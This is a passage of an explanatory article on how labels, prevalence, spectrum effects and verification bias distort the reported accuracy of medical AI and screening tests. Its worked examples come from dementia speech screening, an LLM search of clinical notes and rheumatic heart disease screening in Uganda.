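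Biomarkers can show Alzheimer's pathology while the patient is alive, using PET scans for amyloid or tau, or measurements of these proteins in blood or spinal fluid. Trudel and colleagues used PET to scan 76 patients at a Montreal memory clinic for both proteins, usually within three months of a diagnosis that doctors had made without seeing the scans. Of the 32 with typical Alzheimer's dementia, 25 (78%) were positive for both. That is close to the 80% confirmed at autopsy in the much larger American group, and scans don't require waiting several years. But a positive scan, like a positive autopsy, doesn't prove that amyloid and tau are causing the patient's symptoms.

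### Biomarkers as labels in AI studies

Xue and colleagues used biomarkers only to check a model trained on clinical diagnoses, but Xu, Western and colleagues (2025) used them to choose the labels for training and testing. Their model, described in *Protein-based Diagnosis and Analysis of Co-pathologies Across Neurodegenerative Diseases*, classifies people from proteins in spinal fluid or blood. They counted people as Alzheimer's cases only if their biomarkers were positive, and as healthy controls only if their biomarkers were negative.

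In the same study, a blood test for p-tau217, a form of the tau protein, had an AUC of 0.88 in one test group and 0.91 in another when biomarkers had helped to define the cases and controls, but only 0.78 against clinical diagnosis alone. Some of the difference probably comes from removing wrong diagnoses. But Xu and colleagues had also removed people whose symptoms and biomarkers conflicted, such as cognitively normal people with Alzheimer's pathology, which makes the task easier, as leaving out disputed EEGs does. Biomarkers of one disease also tend to match each other more closely than they match a doctor's opinion.

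The change has so far mostly been limited to Alzheimer's disease. Xu and colleagues still relied on clinical diagnosis for Parkinson's disease, frontotemporal dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies, because none of these has a well-validated biomarker. Their model's F1 scores on spinal fluid were 0.93 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.40 for frontotemporal dementia and 0.15 for dementia with Lewy bodies. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1. Uncertain labels may partly explain the two lower scores, but the test set also contained only 14 people with frontotemporal dementia and 11 with dementia with Lewy bodies.

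Vöglein and colleagues included only autopsies up to 2017 so that their figures would describe diagnosis before biomarkers came into wider use. They expect that doctors who use biomarkers may now be more accurate. If so, clinical labels from recent patients will be more accurate than those in the older records used to train models such as the one by Xue and colleagues. Researchers who combine old and recent records can allow for this difference only if the dataset includes which patients had a biomarker test before their diagnosis.

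## Speech in primary care: what prevalence does to a screening result

Most of the people in the dementia studies had already seen a specialist, but many people with early impairment never do. In an editorial quoted in *How Patients Speak May Signal Cognitive Impairment* (2026), Gabriela Meade and Hugo Botha of the Mayo Clinic say that primary care doctors diagnose only 8% of the expected cases of mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Short appointments make it hard to test every older patient, and the US Preventive Services Task Force has found too little evidence to judge whether such screening does more good than harm. An AI that analysed recordings of ordinary appointments could pick out the patients worth testing.

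Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, built and tested an AI of this kind. JAMA Neurology published the study in June 2026. They recorded routine visits by 787 patients in New York and 179 in Chicago, all aged 55 or older and with no recorded diagnosis of dementia or MCI. They cut each recording into 30-second segments and used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to convert the sound of each segment into a list of numbers. A classifier estimated the chance of impairment from each list, and a final step combined the segment scores into one score per patient.

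The researchers trained the AI on the New York recordings and tested it on the Chicago ones, where it had a sensitivity of 68.2%, a specificity of 63.6% and a PPV of 30.4%.

### A ten-minute test as the label

The reference label came from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a roughly ten-minute, 30-point test of memory, attention, language and other abilities. Research staff gave it straight after the appointment. Patients counted as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below the average for people of their age and education, and 21% met that definition.

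The cut-off largely determines the prevalence. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, which real scores don't, about 16% of the people used to set the norms would count as impaired by definition. A cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations would reduce that to 7%. The 21% is the share of people who scored low, not the share of patients with a brain disease.

Low scores and clinical diagnoses overlap only partly. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* cites one study in which the MoCA was 90% sensitive and 87% specific for MCI at a cut-off of 25 points, and another in which it was 81% sensitive and 77% specific at 21 points. Suppose the second pair of figures applied to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had MCI. Then 162 patients with MCI and 184 without it would score low, so fewer than half of the low scorers would have MCI. This is only a rough guide to the speech study,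 which used a different cut-off.

A neurologist would want to know whether the patient's thinking had declined, since some people have always scored low on such tests. Practical Neurology's *Clinical Approach to Neurocognitive Symptoms* (2026) notes that an account from someone who knows the patient and an assessment of daily functioning help distinguish normal ageing, MCI and dementia. A MoCA score includes neither. The neurologist would also look for a cause, which might be treatable. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, another speech study in New York, set a stricter standard for patients without an existing diagnosis code, requiring a MoCA score of 18 to 25, a rating on a separate dementia scale and a neurologist's confirmation.

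*Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Colonel and colleagues suggest the AI could select patients for a brief test such as the MoCA. The MoCA is still a reasonable reference for that use, because a clinic would need to know how many of the selected patients would do badly on the test, and the study measures this.

### The result in 1,000 patients

The table applies the Chicago sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at three prevalences.

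| Prevalence | Impaired, flagged | Impaired, missed | False alarms | Correctly not flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 136 | 64 | 291 | 509 | 32% |
| 10% | 68 | 32 | 328 | 572 | 17% |
| 5% | 34 | 16 | 346 | 604 | 9% |

As prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the AI flags only slightly fewer people, because most of its flags were already false alarms at 20%. But the number of impaired people it flags falls by three-quarters.

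Psychiatric News gives the AI's overall accuracy as about 73%, but that figure is the AUC, which measures how well the AI ranks patients, not how many answers it gets right. At 20% prevalence, the AI gets 645 of the 1,000 answers right, or about 65%, while a program that flagged nobody would get 800 right.

Bayes' rule gives the PPV directly for any prevalence p:

PPV = p·Se / [p·Se + (1−p)(1−Sp)]

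The numerator is the share of all patients who are impaired and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged. The same rule is easier to use with odds. At 20% prevalence, 200 patients are impaired and 800 are not, so the odds of impairment are 200/800, or 0.25. A flag multiplies these odds by the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI flags an impaired person than an unimpaired one:

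Positive likelihood ratio = Se / (1−Sp) = 0.682 / 0.364 = 1.87

The odds after a flag are therefore 0.25 × 1.87 = 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32%. At 10% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1/9 to 0.21, a probability of 17%.

The negative likelihood ratio is the factor by which the odds of impairment change when the AI doesn't flag a patient. It is (1−Se)/Sp = 0.318/0.636 = 0.50. At 20% prevalence, a patient who isn't flagged still has an 11% chance of impairment, which is too high to rule it out.

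These ratios are weak. At 10% prevalence, a flagged patient is more likely than not to be impaired only if the positive likelihood ratio exceeds 9. To reach that with the same sensitivity, the AI would need a specificity above 92%. The 2025 version of the paper nevertheless concludes that the models identified impairment "with high accuracy".

The study reports a PPV of 30.4% in Chicago, slightly below the 32% in the table, because prevalence there was probably about 19%, the level at which the published sensitivity and specificity produce a PPV of 30.4%. For a clinic with 10% prevalence, the researchers project a PPV of 16%, compared with 17% here. Assuming that the 30.4% applied at a prevalence of exactly 20% gives their figure.

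Whether a PPV of 17% is acceptable depends on the follow-up to a positive result. If each flagged patient takes a MoCA, a clinic with 10% prevalence would give 396 tests to find 68 impaired patients, or about six tests per patient found. Testing everyone would take ten tests per impaired patient but, by the study's definition of impairment, would miss none. Screening with the AI first therefore avoids about 60% of the tests but misses about a third of the impaired patients.

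Prevalence can also be much higher. *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers* found unrecognised MCI in 62.3% of older patients at publicly funded American clinics. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 76%. But the two studies defined impairment differently, which may explain part of the gap between 21% and 62%.

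### One threshold in two cities

Colonel and colleagues prepared the audio in three ways and chose a threshold for each, aiming for a PPV of about 30% at 20% prevalence. They kept the same thresholds in Chicago.

| Audio | Sensitivity, specificity in New York | Sensitivity, specificity in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 82.1%, 52.4% | 51.7%, 72.6% |
| Noise reduced | 83.4%, 44.4% | 68.2%, 63.6% |
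| Patient's voice separated | 83.9%, 50.6% | 49.4%, 73.6% |

All three versions lost sensitivity and gained specificity. With noise-reduced audio, the AUC was 0.727 in both cities, so the AI ranked patients about equally well. Its scores must have been lower in Chicago, so fewer patients reached the threshold, both with and without the condition. Differences in the rooms, patients or conversations could explain this. Visits were also about six minutes shorter in Chicago, so the AI had less speech to analyze.

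The PPV in Chicago was 30.4% for all three versions, although one missed a third of the impaired patients and the others missed about half.

The headline sensitivity is also the highest of the three. According to the methods section, the researchers would pick the best classifier by AUC, and in New York the unprocessed audio had the highest AUC, at 0.733. Under that rule, the Chicago sensitivity would have been 51.7%. The AUCs differed very little, so choosing the noise-reduced version is defensible, but if its Chicago result influenced that choice, the result is no longer a fully independent check.

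The published 95% interval for the 68.2% sensitivity is 61.8 to 74.6%, which is too narrow for the number of patients. At 19% prevalence, Chicago had about 34 impaired patients, and detecting 23 of them gives an interval of roughly 50 to 83%. The published interval probably reflects how much the results varied between versions of the model trained on different parts of the New York data, all tested on the same Chicago patients.

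### Why sensitivity and specificity change with the patients

The 1,000-patient table assumes that only prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes". That works for a first calculation, but when a clinic has fewer impaired patients, its patients usually differ in other ways too.

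An AI's sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients, even if the AI stays the same and every label is correct. Suppose it flags 90% of people with dementia and 60% of those with MCI. If half the impaired patients at a memory clinic have dementia and the rest have MCI, its sensitivity there is 75%. If only one in ten of the impaired patients at a general practice has dementia, its sensitivity is 63%. Specificity depends on who the unimpaired people are. If the AI flags 10% of healthy volunteers but 40% of people with depression or poor hearing, its specificity is 90% among the volunteers and 75% in a clinic where half of the unimpaired patients have one of those problems.

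Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show how sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence when a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. In their simulation, each person has a true value, such as a blood sugar level, and the test measures it with some error. Mistakes are most common among people close to the cut-off. When the whole population shifts towards health, a larger share of the people with the disease are just past the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. A smaller share of the healthy people are close to it, so specificity rises.

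How values are distributed in the population matters as much as the prevalence. With 20% of people diseased, the simulated test was 85% sensitive and 95% specific when values formed a single bell curve, but 98% sensitive and 99% specific when the diseased and healthy people formed two separate groups.

In the speech study, impairment means scoring at least one standard deviation below average. If scores follow a bell curve, more than half of the people below that cut-off are within half a standard deviation of it. Their speech may hardly differ from that of people just above the cut-off, which could explain some of the AI's errors.

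Referral also changes the mix of patients. If doctors used the AI only on patients who complained about their memory, prevalence would be higher and impaired patients would probably be easier to detect. But many of the unimpaired patients would have some other problem that affects their speech, so specificity would probably fall.

Published studies show the same tendency. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Across 6,909 accuracy studies in Cochrane reviews, sensitivity rose with prevalence and specificity fell. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence would be expected to have about 85% sensitivity and 81%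 specificity in the quarter with the highest. Errors in the reference labels can also produce these associations.

The PPVs in the 1,000-patient table are therefore approximate. If a clinic has 10% prevalence because its patients are healthier, sensitivity might fall to 60% and specificity rise to 70%. The PPV would be 18%, almost the same as before, but the AI would miss 40 of the 100 impaired patients instead of 32.

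The patients who agreed to take part may also differ from those who did not. Of the 2,894 people the researchers reached by telephone, 60% declined, and people worried about their memory could have been more or less likely to accept. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers recruited extra impaired patients, which would make the 21% artificially high. The 2025 version of the paper instead reports that the researchers invited a random selection of patients and used extra copies of impaired patients' recordings only to train the AI.

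Such copies help a classifier learn about the rarer group, but they also change what its scores mean. Suppose a developer trains an AI on equal numbers of impaired and unimpaired people, and it gives a patient a score of 0.5. Speech like this patient's was equally common in both groups in the training sample, so in a clinic with 10% prevalence, the patient's chance of impairment is still 10%.

The threshold that gives the most correct answers on a balanced sample will usually be too low for a clinic with 10% prevalence, if the clinic also wants the most correct answers. On the balanced sample, a one-point gain in sensitivity corrects as many answers as a one-point gain in specificity. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, the gain in sensitivity corrects one answer and the gain in specificity corrects nine.

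### Studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately

The largest spectrum effects tend to come from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it as separate groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says these studies typically compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises both sensitivity and specificity. It cites Lijmer and colleagues' analysis of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overstated performance threefold.

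"Threefold" refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of only about 87% each.

Sensitivity and specificity, like prevalence, can differ between a study and the general population. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that is 97% sensitive and 97% specific in a case-control study, but 72% and 92% in the general population. At 10% prevalence, the case-control figures imply a PPV of 78% and the general-population figures a PPV of 50%, so a doctor who corrected only for prevalence would be far too confident in a positive result.

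*Development and classification accuracy of an automated cognitive screening tool* (2025) compared 53 cognitively normal older adults with 51 who were impaired, using a working-memory test and short speaking tasks. The best combination of tasks had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the recorded appointments. The tasks could account for much of that gap, since a memory test measures impairment more directly than conversation during an appointment does. The choice of participants could also account for some of it, and separating the two effects would require testing both tools on the same patients.

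*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers also can't calculate a useful PPV from such a sample, because they chose the ratio of cases to controls themselves. In a sample that is 49% impaired, the speech AI's 68.2% sensitivity and 63.6% specificity would give a PPV of 64%, twice the PPV at 20% prevalence.

### F1 and prevalence

Many AI papers report an F1 score instead of sensitivity and specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

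F1 = 2·Se·PPV / (Se + PPV) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of impaired people flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of impaired people missed. Because PPV is part of the formula, F1 changes with prevalence. Some researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 for detecting impaired people and the F1 for detecting healthy ones. The table gives F1 and macro F1 for the speech AI's Chicago sensitivity and specificity.

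| Prevalence | F1 for impairment | Macro F1 | F1 for impairment if everyone is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

In a nearly balanced sample, the AI's F1 for impairment is no better than that of a program that flags everyone. Such a program has a macro F1 of only 0.33, because it identifies no one as healthy.

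Colonel and colleagues report a maximum F1 for impairment of about 0.50 in New York and 0.46 in Chicago. These scores are higher than the 0.43 in the table partly because they come from the threshold that gave the best F1 on the data being scored. A clinic would have to set its threshold in advance.

### Replacing self-reported diagnoses: the Sheffield study

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, studied labels that are even easier to collect than a MoCA score. Their online tool, CognoMemory, asks people 14 questions and analyses transcripts of their answers. Of the 720 people in the training data, 684 came from volunteer registers, social media and similar sources. These volunteers reported their own diagnoses, which could be out of date or wrong.

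According to the paper, about 80% of the impaired participants came through clinical services. But its participant table shows 27 of 115 (23%) in the training data, so most of the training labels for impairment were self-reported.

All 720 had also taken online tests of attention, memory and executive function (planning and mental control). The researchers used the scores to give everyone a new label. In the most successful version, they labelled people as having MCI if their memory score was between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, and as having dementia if it was lower. For the 109 participants who had a MoCA score, that score took priority.

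The researchers then trained the same kinds of language model on the old labels and the new ones, and tested both sets of models on 150 other people with diagnoses confirmed in clinics: 23 with dementia, 50 with MCI and 77 healthy. They also used three outside collections of recordings. The scores below are macro F1.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on memory-score labels |
|---|---|---|
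| Impaired or healthy, question with the largest gain | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Impaired or healthy, all questions combined | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Dementia, MCI or healthy, all questions combined | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pitt collection, impaired or healthy | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ADReSS collection, impaired or healthy | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PROCESS-2 collection, impaired or healthy | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The first result in the abstract is the rise from 0.70 to 0.83. The average gain on the two-way task was smaller, at 0.083, but results improved on all three outside collections, so the effect is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

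Relabelling made 140 people with no confirmed diagnosis usable for training, so some of the gain could come from having more examples rather than better labels. Pahar and colleagues also tried nine sets of new labels and highlighted the best. Objective scores did not always help; labels based on attention scores and cut-offs from an outside study lowered the average F1 by 0.032.

Memory scores are also poor at separating dementia from MCI. The average score was 78.8 for participants labelled with dementia and 77.2 for those with MCI. The new rule put the boundary for dementia at about 76.8, so a person with the average dementia score would have been relabelled as having MCI unless a MoCA score overrode the rule.

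The Sheffield macro F1 of 0.83 can't be compared with the F1 of 0.46 from the Chicago appointments, because nearly half of the Sheffield test group was impaired and macro F1 also measures how well the AI recognises healthy people. An AI with 83% sensitivity and 83% specificity would have a macro F1 of about 0.83 in the Sheffield group. At 10% prevalence, its F1 for impairment would be 0.49 and its PPV 35%. Even those figures assume it would work equally well on ordinary patients. In the test group, people with dementia were on average nine years older than the healthy participants, so some of the AI's accuracy could have come from detecting signs of age.

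### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Errors in training labels change the AI itself, while errors in test labels change only its measured accuracy. The two effects can look alike in a results table. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 83% of the impaired people and 83% of the healthy people in the Sheffield test group, but a tenth of the test labels in each group are wrong at random. Its apparent sensitivity would be 76% and its apparent specificity 77%, even though the AI would be no worse. That loss of about seven points is almost as large as the average gain from relabelling.

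Pahar and colleagues avoided this confusion by changing only the training labels and testing against the clinical diagnoses. If they had also relabelled the test group by memory score, F1 might have risen only because the training and test labels followed the same rule.

In the study by Colonel and colleagues, the MoCA supplied the labels for both training the AI in New York and testing it in Chicago. Random errors, such as a low score after a poor night's sleep, make the AI harder to train if they occur in the New York data and lower its measured accuracy if they occur in the Chicago data. A systematic error could instead raise the measured accuracy. If the MoCA underrates people who speak English as a second language, and they also pause more when they talk, the AI could learn to flag them and the test would count those flags as correct. The researchers could have checked for this without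 retraining the AI if neurologists had examined the 179 Chicago patients.

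## Cognitive concerns in clinical notes: when the AI's own output decides which cases experts check

Patients and relatives often notice memory trouble before a test can detect it. Researchers call this subjective cognitive decline, and people who have it develop dementia about twice as often as people who don't. It has no standard diagnostic code, so the only record of it is usually a sentence in a doctor's notes.

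*Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Amariglio and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to find mentions of cognitive concerns in clinical notes at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. The researchers selected 15,750 people aged 65 or older whose first recorded cognitive test was normal, and collected 605,177 notes from the year before each test. They split the notes into passages of up to 300 words. Med42-v2-8B, a small open model adapted to clinical text, screened every passage and flagged any that seemed to mention a concern. GPT-4o, a more expensive OpenAI model, then checked only the flagged passages, confirming or rejecting each one. Together, the models found concerns in 7,394 notes (1.2%), which belonged to 2,175 people (13.8%).

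The reported sensitivity of 95.7%, specificity of 98.5% and PPV of 93.5% come from 500 hand-labelled passages. A random sample of 500 would have included only about half a dozen passages that mentioned a concern, too few to measure sensitivity reliably, so the researchers sampled separately from the passages the first model had flagged and those it had rejected. This is a sensible way to find rare cases, but the resulting sample doesn't resemble the archive, and the sensitivity calculated from it can be far too high.

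### One reader for most of the labels

Two annotators independently labelled the same 100 passages. They agreed on 90, with a kappa of 0.70, and a cognitive neurologist settled their disagreements. The annotators then split the other 400 passages evenly, so each of those had only one reader and could not produce a disagreement. The neurologist therefore decided about ten of the 500 labels.

The two models together matched these labels more closely than the annotators matched each other. The published rates imply that the models disagreed with the labels on about ten of the 500 passages, or 2%, whereas the annotators disagreed on 10% of the passages they shared. Annotators would disagree that often if each made independent mistakes on about 5% of passages. If so, about 20 of the 400 labels assigned by a single annotator would be wrong, and even perfect models would have disagreed with the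 labels about 20 times. The models may have disagreed less often because the annotators became more consistent after the first 100 passages, or because the models made some of the same mistakes as the annotators. The article does not say whether the annotators could see the models' answers, or whether the researchers had refined their prompts on any of the same passages.

The labels also reflect only what someone wrote down, so an AI can match every label and still miss patients whose concerns were never recorded. Concerns were less common in the notes of people from poorer neighbourhoods, although other research links such neighbourhoods to a higher risk of dementia. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors there may have had fewer chances to ask about memory and record the answer.

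### Reconstructing the counts

Wang and colleagues report rates for the 500 passages but not the counts behind them. The reconstruction below matches the published rates for both models to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

| First model | Concern | No concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 49 | 139 |
| Rejected | 2 | 359 | 361 |
| Total | 92 | 408 | 500 |

The first model's sensitivity is 90/92, or 97.8%, and its PPV is 90/139, or 64.7%, as published. GPT-4o then confirmed about 88 of the 90 real concerns and six of the 49 false alarms. Wang and colleagues mention two concerns among the passages the first model rejected, which matches the table.

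The reconstruction conflicts with the article's methods section, according to which the researchers sampled flagged and rejected passages at a ratio of 3 to 1, or 375 flagged and 125 rejected. With a PPV of 64.7%, about half of the 500 passages would then contain a concern, and the reported sensitivity and specificity would produce a final PPV of about 98% instead of 93.5%. Also, 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.80 if half the passages contained a concern, but roughly the reported 0.70 if about a fifth did. The researchers probably sampled about three rejected passages for every flagged one.

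### Verification bias and the Begg-Greenes correction

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) shows what happens when researchers check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative. Its example is a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Positive, diseased | Positive, healthy | Negative, diseased | Negative, healthy |
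|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 80 | 90 | 20 | 810 |
| Those checked | 80 | 90 | 2 | 81 |

A researcher who uses only the checked people finds a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, because 18 of the 20 missed cases are left out. Specificity falls to 81/171, or 47%, because most of the correct negatives are left out too. PPV and negative predictive value stay at 47% and 98% because each describes people with a single test result, and the researcher checked a fair sample of each group.

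The Begg-Greenes correction, published by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983, uses the two predictive values to work back to sensitivity:

1. Among the checked positives, find the share with the disease. Here it is 80/170, or 47%.
2. Apply that share to everyone who tested positive. All 170 were checked, so the estimate is 80 people.
3. Among the checked negatives, find the share with the disease, 2/83 or 2.4%, and apply it to all 830 who tested negative. The estimate is 20 people.
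4. Divide the diseased positives by all the diseased people: 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

As a formula,

Corrected sensitivity = n₁·PPV / [n₁·PPV + n₀·(1 − NPV)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people who tested positive and negative, whether or not anyone checked them, and NPV is the negative predictive value. Counting each checked negative ten times, as in the FDA's remedy for discrepant resolution, gives the same answer. The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are no more or less likely to have the disease than those who weren't.

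### What the correction does to the note search

This assumption holds if Wang and colleagues sampled at random within each group. The correction also requires the number of passages in the whole archive that the first model flagged and the number it rejected, which the article does not report. The calculation below therefore assumes that the model flagged 3% of the passages.

Of every 100,000 passages, the first model would flag 3,000 and reject 97,000. At the sample's rates, about 1,940 of the flagged passages (90/139) and about 540 of the rejected ones (2/361) contain a concern. The first model's sensitivity in the archive is then 1,940/2,480, or about 78%, compared with 97.8% in the sample. After GPT-4o discards a few more real concerns, the sensitivity of the whole search is about 77%.

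The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two missed passages. The 95% confidence interval for two in 361 is about 0.07% to 2%, so the first model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 97%. The estimate also depends on the assumed 3%.

| Share of passages flagged (assumed) | First model's sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 25–91% |
| 3% | 78% | 50–97% |
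| 10% | 93% | 78–99% |

The true share could be below 3%. GPT-4o confirmed about two-thirds of the flagged passages in the sample, and 1.2% of notes had a confirmed concern. If every note were a single passage, the first model would have flagged about 1.8% of them. Splitting longer notes into several passages would usually lower that figure.

The PPV of 93.5% needs no such correction, because Med42 first flagged every passage that the two models accept, and the researchers sampled the flagged passages directly. Putting the published sensitivity and specificity into Bayes' rule at 1.2% prevalence gives a PPV of about 44%, which is wrong because the published specificity comes from a sample with a higher share of flagged passages than the archive. With 3% of passages flagged, specificity in the archive would be about 99.9%.

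The search can miss a passage and still identify the patient from another one. Patients with a detected concern had an average of 3.4 notes that mentioned one. If the search finds 77% of passages and a patient's record contains two, it misses both only about 5% of the time, provided the misses are independent. The misses may not be independent, since a doctor who writes in unusual shorthand will probably use it again. Patients with a single vague mention are the most likely to be missed, so the true share with a recorded concern is probably somewhat above 13.8%.

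### An audit with known totals

A hospital in Basel published the totals needed for the correction. Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues wanted to measure the fluid-filled spaces of the brain in people without brain disease (*CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, 2026). To exclude patients with dementia or similar conditions, they had a language model screen 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps. A radiology resident then checked 100 summaries.

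| Result of the screening | All summaries | Checked | Disease found by the resident | Estimated total with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected at step one | 192,829 | 25 | 2 | 15,400 |
| Rejected at step two | 10,895 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged | 7,037 | 50 | 43 | 6,050 |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 96% (43/45). But each checked summary from the first row represents about 7,700 others, and each from the last row about 140. With those weights, sensitivity is 6,050/21,450, or 28%. The plausible range is wide, about 11 to 76%, because this estimate also depends on only two misses. It also assumes that the 25 summaries were a fair sample of their group. Vishwanathan and colleagues call the sample pragmatic and do not say that they drew it at random.

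The consequences for their study are probably much smaller than you would expect from the 28% figure. They excluded a patient if any summary was positive, and there were about 42 summaries per scan, so a patient with dementia had many chances to be detected. Still, the audit doesn't support the paper's claim of high sensitivity.

### When doctors decide who gets checked

In clinical studies, the people who are checked are rarely a random sample. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Doctors used angiography to check for coronary disease in 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive but only 28 of the 407 who tested negative. The scan's sensitivity was 74.1% among the patients they checked, but the Begg-Greenes correction lowers it to 24.0%.

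The corrected figure may be just as misleading. Of the 28 checked patients with a negative scan, 15 had coronary disease, and the correction assumes that more than half of the other 379 did too. Doctors presumably sent those 28 for angiography because something else worried them. Sensitivity would be 83% if every unchecked patient with a positive scan had the disease and no unchecked patient with a negative scan did, and 10% if the reverse were true. The data alone can't narrow that range.

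de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend multiple imputation when the reasons for checking are more complicated. The researcher builds a statistical model that predicts disease from everything recorded about a patient, such as age and symptoms as well as the test result. The model fills in the missing diagnoses many times over, with some random variation each time, and the researcher averages the results. This helps only if the records include whatever influenced the doctors' decisions.

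The correction also fails when almost nobody with a negative result has been checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which men had a biopsy if any of three screening tests was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction hardly changed the estimated sensitivities, but it relied on that one man to represent the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend that future studies check a random sample of people who test negative.

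Verification bias is common in studies of medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, names it as their main limitation, since only seven linked the women who screened negative to a cancer registry. In research on thyroid nodules, pathologists usually examine only the nodules that surgeons remove. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, AI models trained and tested on patients who had surgery probably look better than they would in the wider group that doctors need to sort.

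Some researchers check the remaining cases with a second, weaker reference standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result were supposed to have an X-ray and those with a negative result a phone call about a week later. A phone call can miss a small fracture, so negative results looked more reliable than they were. By chance, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on these patients lowered the negative predictive value below the 97% that the researchers had wanted.

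### Screening for rheumatic heart disease in Uganda

Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, designed their study to make the correction properly. The test was a nurse's short heart scan with a handheld ultrasound device, not an AI, but the statistics are the same. Nurses screened 11,198 schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. All 522 children who screened positive had a full scan, and so did 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative, chosen at random within age groups. At least two members of an expert panel read each full scan without knowing the nurse's result, and a third settled any disagreement.

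| Nurse's result | Disease | No disease | Checked | All children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 98 | 405 | 503 | 503 |
| Negative | 24 | 3,275 | 3,299 | 10,656 |

(The table leaves out 21 children with other heart conditions.)

Among the checked children, sensitivity was 80.3% (98/122). The simple Begg-Greenes correction scales the 24 misses up to about 78 and gives a sensitivity of 56%. Rwebembera and colleagues instead used 70 rounds of multiple imputation, with a model that included each child's age, sex, weight and school class. They estimated sensitivity at 60.0% (95% interval 46.6 to 73.5%). The difference from 56% is plausible because the unchecked children were more than a year younger on average, so the checked children did not exactly represent them. Specificity rose from 89.0% to 96.3%, and PPV stayed at 19.5%.

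The paper also reports that screening missed no advanced cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers fully scanned only a random 31% of the children who screened negative. Screening detected only two children at stage C, the more advanced of the stages found. If it had missed two others, there would be an almost 50% chance that the sample included neither.

### How precisely a study can measure sensitivity

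When a study checks everyone, the precision of its sensitivity depends on the number of diseased cases:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √[Se(1−Se) / n]

Here n is the number of diseased cases, and the margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval. Rwebembera and colleagues planned for a sensitivity of 92% and a margin of 10 points, which requires 29 cases. At an expected prevalence of 1%, they needed to check roughly 2,800 children. For a sensitivity of 60%, the same margin requires 92 cases. They found 122, which would have given a margin of about nine points if they had checked everyone. The actual margin was more than 13 points, because they had to estimate the total number of missed cases from a sample.

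When a study samples cases by the AI's verdict, a different formula applies:

Margin of error ≈ 1.96 × Se(1−Se) × √[(1−PPV)/a + NPV/b]

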